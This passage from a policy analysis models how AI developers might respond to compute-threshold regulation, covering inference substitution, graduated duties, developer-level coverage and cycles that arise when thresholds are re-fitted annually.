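The third column assumes 15 new AI models a year in each order of magnitude of training compute, in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives a sense of K, citing an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. Duties that delay a release cost far more, since a product that earns $1 billion a year loses $25 million of revenue in nine days and $100 million in about five weeks.

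The extra cost grows with the square of the distance, so a small reduction costs almost nothing. A developer with r = 1.1 pays $1 million to get below the threshold, while one with r = 3 pays $400 million. For the same reason, American banks near $10 billion in assets gave up little profit by shrinking slightly.

The exchange rate may be less favorable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* allows that three orders of magnitude of inference may replace only two of training. Capability then depends on T × I^(2/3), and the developer would plan to spend two-thirds as much on inference as on training. With r = 1.5, that is $150 million on training and $100 million on inference. Cutting training to $100 million means multiplying inference by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, so the total rises from $250 million to $284 million. Avoidance costs about $34 million instead of $25 million. The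 cutoffs in the table fall slightly, to 1.09, 1.43 and 1.84.

### Comparing the response with drift

An analyst who plotted capability against training compute before the rule would overestimate the effect of training. Developers who used ten times as much training compute also used ten times as much inference compute, so the fitted line includes the gains from both. A threshold breaks this link between training and inference compute. A developer that reduces its training run from r = 1.5 to the threshold ends up with a system as capable as the fitted line predicts for a run 1.5 times as large. The cutoff therefore also gives the largest error that avoidance introduces into the fitted line.

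Technical drift introduces an error of the same kind. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the older estimates, a training run at the threshold matches one 2.5 times as large from a year earlier. This error is larger than any in the table, and it applies to every AI model, not just the few near the threshold. Amodei's faster estimate from early 2025, that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year, would shorten the times in the last column by a third. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in late 2026 suggest that the pace has since increased.

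This comparison assumes that inference becomes more efficient at the same rate as training. If only training became more efficient, developers would spread the savings over both, and drift would take twice as long to match each response, including 18 months for the response to duties of $100 million.

Light duties thus barely change the fitted relation, which still predicts well, as it does under what Leeper and Zha call modest interventions. Heavy duties can lead a developer to train an AI model at the threshold that is as capable as the old relation predicts for a run twice the size. But drift may change the relation more than either kind of duty within a year or so, so a regulator that finds unexpectedly capable systems below a threshold with light duties should suspect drift first.

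If a legislature lowers a threshold tenfold without reducing the duties, avoidance becomes much more attractive relative to the size of the run. At 10^25 FLOP, t is about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so duties of $1 million move developers with r up to 1.4, and duties of $25 million move those with r up to 2.9.

### What the model leaves out

Secrecy could raise or lower the cutoff for a real change in training. A developer that dislikes disclosing its methods has a higher K than its compliance budget suggests. But since outsiders cannot see its compute figures, it may prefer to change how it counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute rule has to settle: whether the computation that generates artificial training data counts, whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and how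 to treat an AI model that keeps learning after release. Where the rule leaves such a question open, choosing the answer that gives a lower count costs much less than $25 million of extra inference.

Reputation probably discourages avoidance, because customers and officials may distrust a company whose training runs always end just below the threshold. Competition also discourages it, because a rival that trains the larger model and accepts the duties can charge less. In the example, avoidance raises inference spending from $150 million to $225 million for the same number of answers, so each answer costs 50% more and probably takes longer. If the duties delay release, however, the developer that stayed below the threshold reaches the market first.

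The developer's choice also depends on how it expects the rules to change. Suppose the duties cost $25 million, spread evenly over two years, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator will lower the threshold below the compute used in its run after the first year. Avoidance then saves $18.75 million on average, and the cutoff falls from 1.5 to 1.43.

The model also includes only one substitute for training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes another, called model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to an existing AI model and then trains the larger model. Studies report that this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute. Developers would adopt most such techniques anyway to save money. The threshold adds K to the benefit, so it changes the decision only for techniques that were slightly too expensive before.

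### Estimating only what the decision needs

A regulator rarely knows K, t or the exchange rate, but it can make some decisions without knowing them separately. In *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua discuss a principle they call Marschak's maxim, after Jacob Marschak. The maxim is that an economist should choose a method that can answer a well-posed question with as few assumptions as possible.

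Suppose compute records show hardly any training runs between the threshold and 1.3 times the threshold, and normal numbers above that. In the model, √(K/t) is then 0.3. If the regulator doubles the cost of the duties, the cutoff moves to 1 + 0.3 × √2, or about 1.42, times the threshold. The regulator can predict this without knowing what a run or compliance costs, and the prediction is also approximately right for other exchange rates.

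Economists call a quantity like this 0.3 a sufficient statistic. Raj Chetty introduced the term to policy evaluation in 2009 to describe measurable responses that let an economist calculate how a policy change affects people's welfare without estimating a full structural model. Kleven later argued that the versions economists can put into practice are themselves structural. The example supports his argument, because 1.42 depends on the assumption that the cost rises with the square of the distance.

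If the duties and the price of computation stay the same, the same number gives a prediction of 1 + 0.3 × √10, or 1.95, for a threshold ten times lower. It can't be used to predict the effect of counting inference, because no developer in the data has faced that rule. Todd and Wolpin (2023) note that economists can evaluate an existing program by comparing people with and without it, but that a structural model of an untried program needs policy-invariant parameters. Redesigned thresholds are usually untried, so the full model is more useful for them.

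### Gradual duties and counted inference

A developer with r = 1.5 cuts its training run to the threshold because the full cost of the duties applies as soon as a run exceeds it. A regulator could instead make the duties grow with the run, for example by requiring 50 cents of safety testing for every dollar of training above the threshold. A developer with r = 1.5 that kept to its plan would still pay $25 million. But each dollar of training above the threshold would now cost $1.50, and the cheapest mix would have a training run smaller than planned by a factor of √1.5, or 1.22, which puts the run at 1.22 times the threshold.

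The largest error in the fitted relation falls from a factor of 1.5 to 1.22. But every developer above the threshold now cuts its training by a factor of 1.22, including those with the largest runs, who would not change their training under a notch. An analyst looking for bunching would see only a small part of this response.

Many duties cannot grow smoothly with compute. For example, a company either publishes a safety framework or does not. Tiered requirements come close to smooth growth, and Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend them in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. If a regulator split duties costing $25 million into five steps of $5 million, a developer would shrink a run to avoid a step only if the run was planned at most 22 percent above it.

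Counting inference toward the threshold removes this way around it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes converting inference beyond the customary amount into training compute and adding it to the total. At the less favorable exchange rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 1,000 times the customary computation per answer would count as a run of 10^26 FLOP. Developers will still gain by using more inference if the official exchange rate is too low, and will shift back toward training if it is too high.

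A threshold on total spending, T + I, would need no exchange rate. The developer has already chosen the mix with the lowest total, so it cannot reduce the total without giving up capability. But nobody knows the total when training starts, because it depends on how many people use the system. Such a threshold would also cover a popular, harmless chatbot long before a dangerous system with few users.

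Counting inference per answer avoids that problem but gives developers a reason to leave the extra computation to others. A developer could sell a system with a low default setting, and customers could run it many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* lists such repeated sampling among the ways to get leading performance from models trained below 10^25 FLOP, along with combining several models' answers and building agents around them. A regulator would struggle to track these methods. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* acknowledges that enforcement would be hardest in mathematics and coding, where inference can make up for so much training that hundreds of smaller models would need monitoring.

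### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual AI models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Under this rule, K in the model doesn't depend on the size of any single run, so a developer has no reason to swap training for inference, and the relation between training compute and capability doesn't change.

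They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates, since companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods. It would also let a regulator address risks that don't come from any one AI model, such as a company guarding a powerful algorithm badly or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

A spending threshold gives companies an incentive to reduce the spending that counts toward it. If a company could replace counted research spending with uncounted spending as easily as the developer in the model replaces training, duties of $25 million would affect companies that planned to spend up to $1.16 billion. That is a smaller proportional response than the factor of 1.5 for a $100 million run. A company could also divide its research among several affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat firms under common control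 as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. Relabeling research as customer service would be less obvious, for the same reasons that a cap on research compute is hard to audit.

They worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to companies well behind the leaders, and concede that developer-level coverage might then be inadequate. Drift makes such spread likely for any fixed level of ability.

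Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures, at least for now. Like Heim and Koessler, they consider training compute hard to circumvent, partly because a model trained with more compute tends to perform better at any fixed amount of inference. But a threshold gives developers a reason to use more inference.

California's SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Most of its duties apply only to frontier models, however, so a frontier developer still has a reason to keep its next run below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a variant in which one large run brings all of a company's risky activities under the rule. That would strengthen a company's incentive to avoid its first run above the threshold, but remove the incentive for every run after that.

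A regulator must also decide how to divide duties between the company that builds a general-purpose AI model and the companies that adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe. A simple case of the paper's model, with invented numbers and revenue shared equally, shows why.

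Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million of revenue, and a company that adds x units pays x² million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds half a unit, so the product has a safety level of 1.0 and each company earns $0.75 million. The regulator then requires the adapting company to bring the product to at least 0.9. The original developer knows its partner must meet that minimum regardless, so it adds nothing and earns $0.9 million. The adapting company pays for all the safety and earns $0.09 million. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the product already met the minimum without it.

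Standards for both companies can avoid this. If the original developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns $0.84 million, more than it would without any rule. Each company gains because the rule commits the other to meet its standard. A compute threshold that exempts the original developer but covers a company that modifies its model risks the first outcome.

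Open-source exemptions also let a developer respond to the rule by choosing how open to make its model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyzes this choice and finds that, in some cases, a stricter definition of open source leads to more openness and helps the company adapting the model at the original developer's expense.

### Several measures at once

A rule with two tests can cover AI models that meet both or those that meet either. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that met both its compute test and its cost test, so a developer needed to get under only one. Suppose it costs $25 million to get under a compute threshold and $40 million to get under a capability threshold. If the duties apply only to models that exceed both, the developer can avoid them for $25 million. If exceeding either is enough, the developer must get under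 both, which costs between $40 million and $65 million. However, the broader rule also covers a larger number of harmless systems.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute with capability tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do, because it spares startups the cost of testing. But a developer that gets under the compute threshold also avoids the tests. A capability trigger that applies to all AI models would prevent this, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties in their own systems.

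Developers may also arrange the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a regulator that licenses AI providers based on test results. In one experiment, the regulator checked results against each prohibited pattern separately and licensed a provider whose results were a mixture of several of them. When the regulator also prohibited every such mixture, the provider stayed out of the market. A rule with several tests therefore needs to specify unacceptable combinations of results as well as a limit for each test.

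### Updates announced in advance

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals and a purpose clause that limits later updates, for example to the most advanced AI models. Announced updates deal with drift. They also come closest to the stable, well-understood rule under which Lucas thought economists could predict how people respond.

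A schedule gives developers dates to plan around. Suppose a threshold will halve on January 1 and the rule exempts AI models finished before then. A developer planning a run at 0.8 times the current threshold can avoid any duties by finishing in December. If it finished in January, the same run would have an r of 1.6.

If updates depend on market data, companies can also try to influence the data. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulates markets in which two sides can use AI models to bargain and a regulator chooses the market rules. Some releases led the regulator to choose different rules even though neither side used the new model, and the change helped one side and hurt the other. A company could similarly manipulate a threshold tied to the largest training run by doing a larger run, although that would be expensive.

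Updating a rule may not reduce gaming much. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 companies that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate. When the rule was precise and machine-readable instead of ambiguous, the share of companies just inside the limit rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. Periodic updates lowered harm slightly but left that share almost unchanged, at 40.9 percent. A design that randomized audits and let the regulator step in when it saw signs of harm lowered the share to 38.0 percent with the same expected number of audits. Most of that reduction came from the harm-based intervention. He chose the parameters instead of estimating them from real companies, so the simulation shows only that such a pattern is possible.

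### Re-fitting the threshold every year

At an annual review, a regulator might re-estimate the compute level at which a dangerous ability appears and move the threshold to match. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of repeatedly re-fitting a model in this way. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

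They write D(θ) for the data that result when a decision-maker uses a model with parameters θ. In each round, the decision-maker fits new parameters to the data that the old ones produced:

θ(next) = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if re-fitting gives the same parameters again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that re-fitting converges to a single stable model if

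ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the parameters, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best fit. β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is a sharp limit for a related method that adjusts the parameters in small steps.

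If a regulator estimates one number by minimizing squared errors, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1. The condition holds when moving the threshold by one order of magnitude shifts the point at which the ability appears by less than one order of magnitude.

A notch violates this condition because a developer close to the threshold either cuts its run all the way down to the threshold or does not change it. Suppose an ability would normally appear in a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, and the duties also cost $100 million. At each review, the regulator finds the smallest run that produced the ability and sets the new threshold 20 percent below it.

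| Review | New threshold (10^26 FLOP) | Extra cost of staying at it | Run in which the ability then appears (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | $8 million | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | $30 million | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.77 | $70 million | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.61 | $128 million | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.20 | $8 million | 1.20 |

After the fourth review, avoiding the threshold costs the developer more than the duties would, so it returns to its original plan. The regulator now sees the ability only at 1.5 × 10^26 and raises the threshold back to its starting value. This cycle repeats forever, even though the technology and the developer's aims never change. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example in which the re-fitted prediction alternates endlessly between 0 and 1.

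The cycle ends if duties increase gradually with compute above the threshold. If the developer must spend 50 cents on testing for each dollar of training above the threshold, it trains at 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP as long as the threshold is below that. The first review sets the threshold at 1.20 × 10^26 FLOP, the second lowers it to 0.98 × 10^26, and later reviews leave it there.

A stable threshold is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Let μ be the part of the bias that does not depend on the prediction, and ε the strength of the bias's response to it. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), but the parameter with the lowest error is μ/(1 − 2ε). If both μ and ε are 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The two are close when responses are weak. When responses are strong, reviewers may find no reason to move a threshold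 only because developers have adapted to it.

The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of the data change for outside reasons while the rest responds to the model. The condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If half of the AI models in a regulator's data come from developers the rule doesn't reach, the other developers can respond twice as strongly before convergence fails. But the regulator's target now moves over time, and the bound on the regulator's accumulated error grows with the total distance the target moves.

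That distance is large for a regulator that wants to keep covering the same level of capability. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, the right threshold falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude between annual reviews. Even with perfect data and no delay, the threshold would be too high by a factor of about 1.6 halfway through the year. Reviewing every six months would reduce the midpoint error to a factor of about 1.3, but would give developers twice as many dates to plan around.
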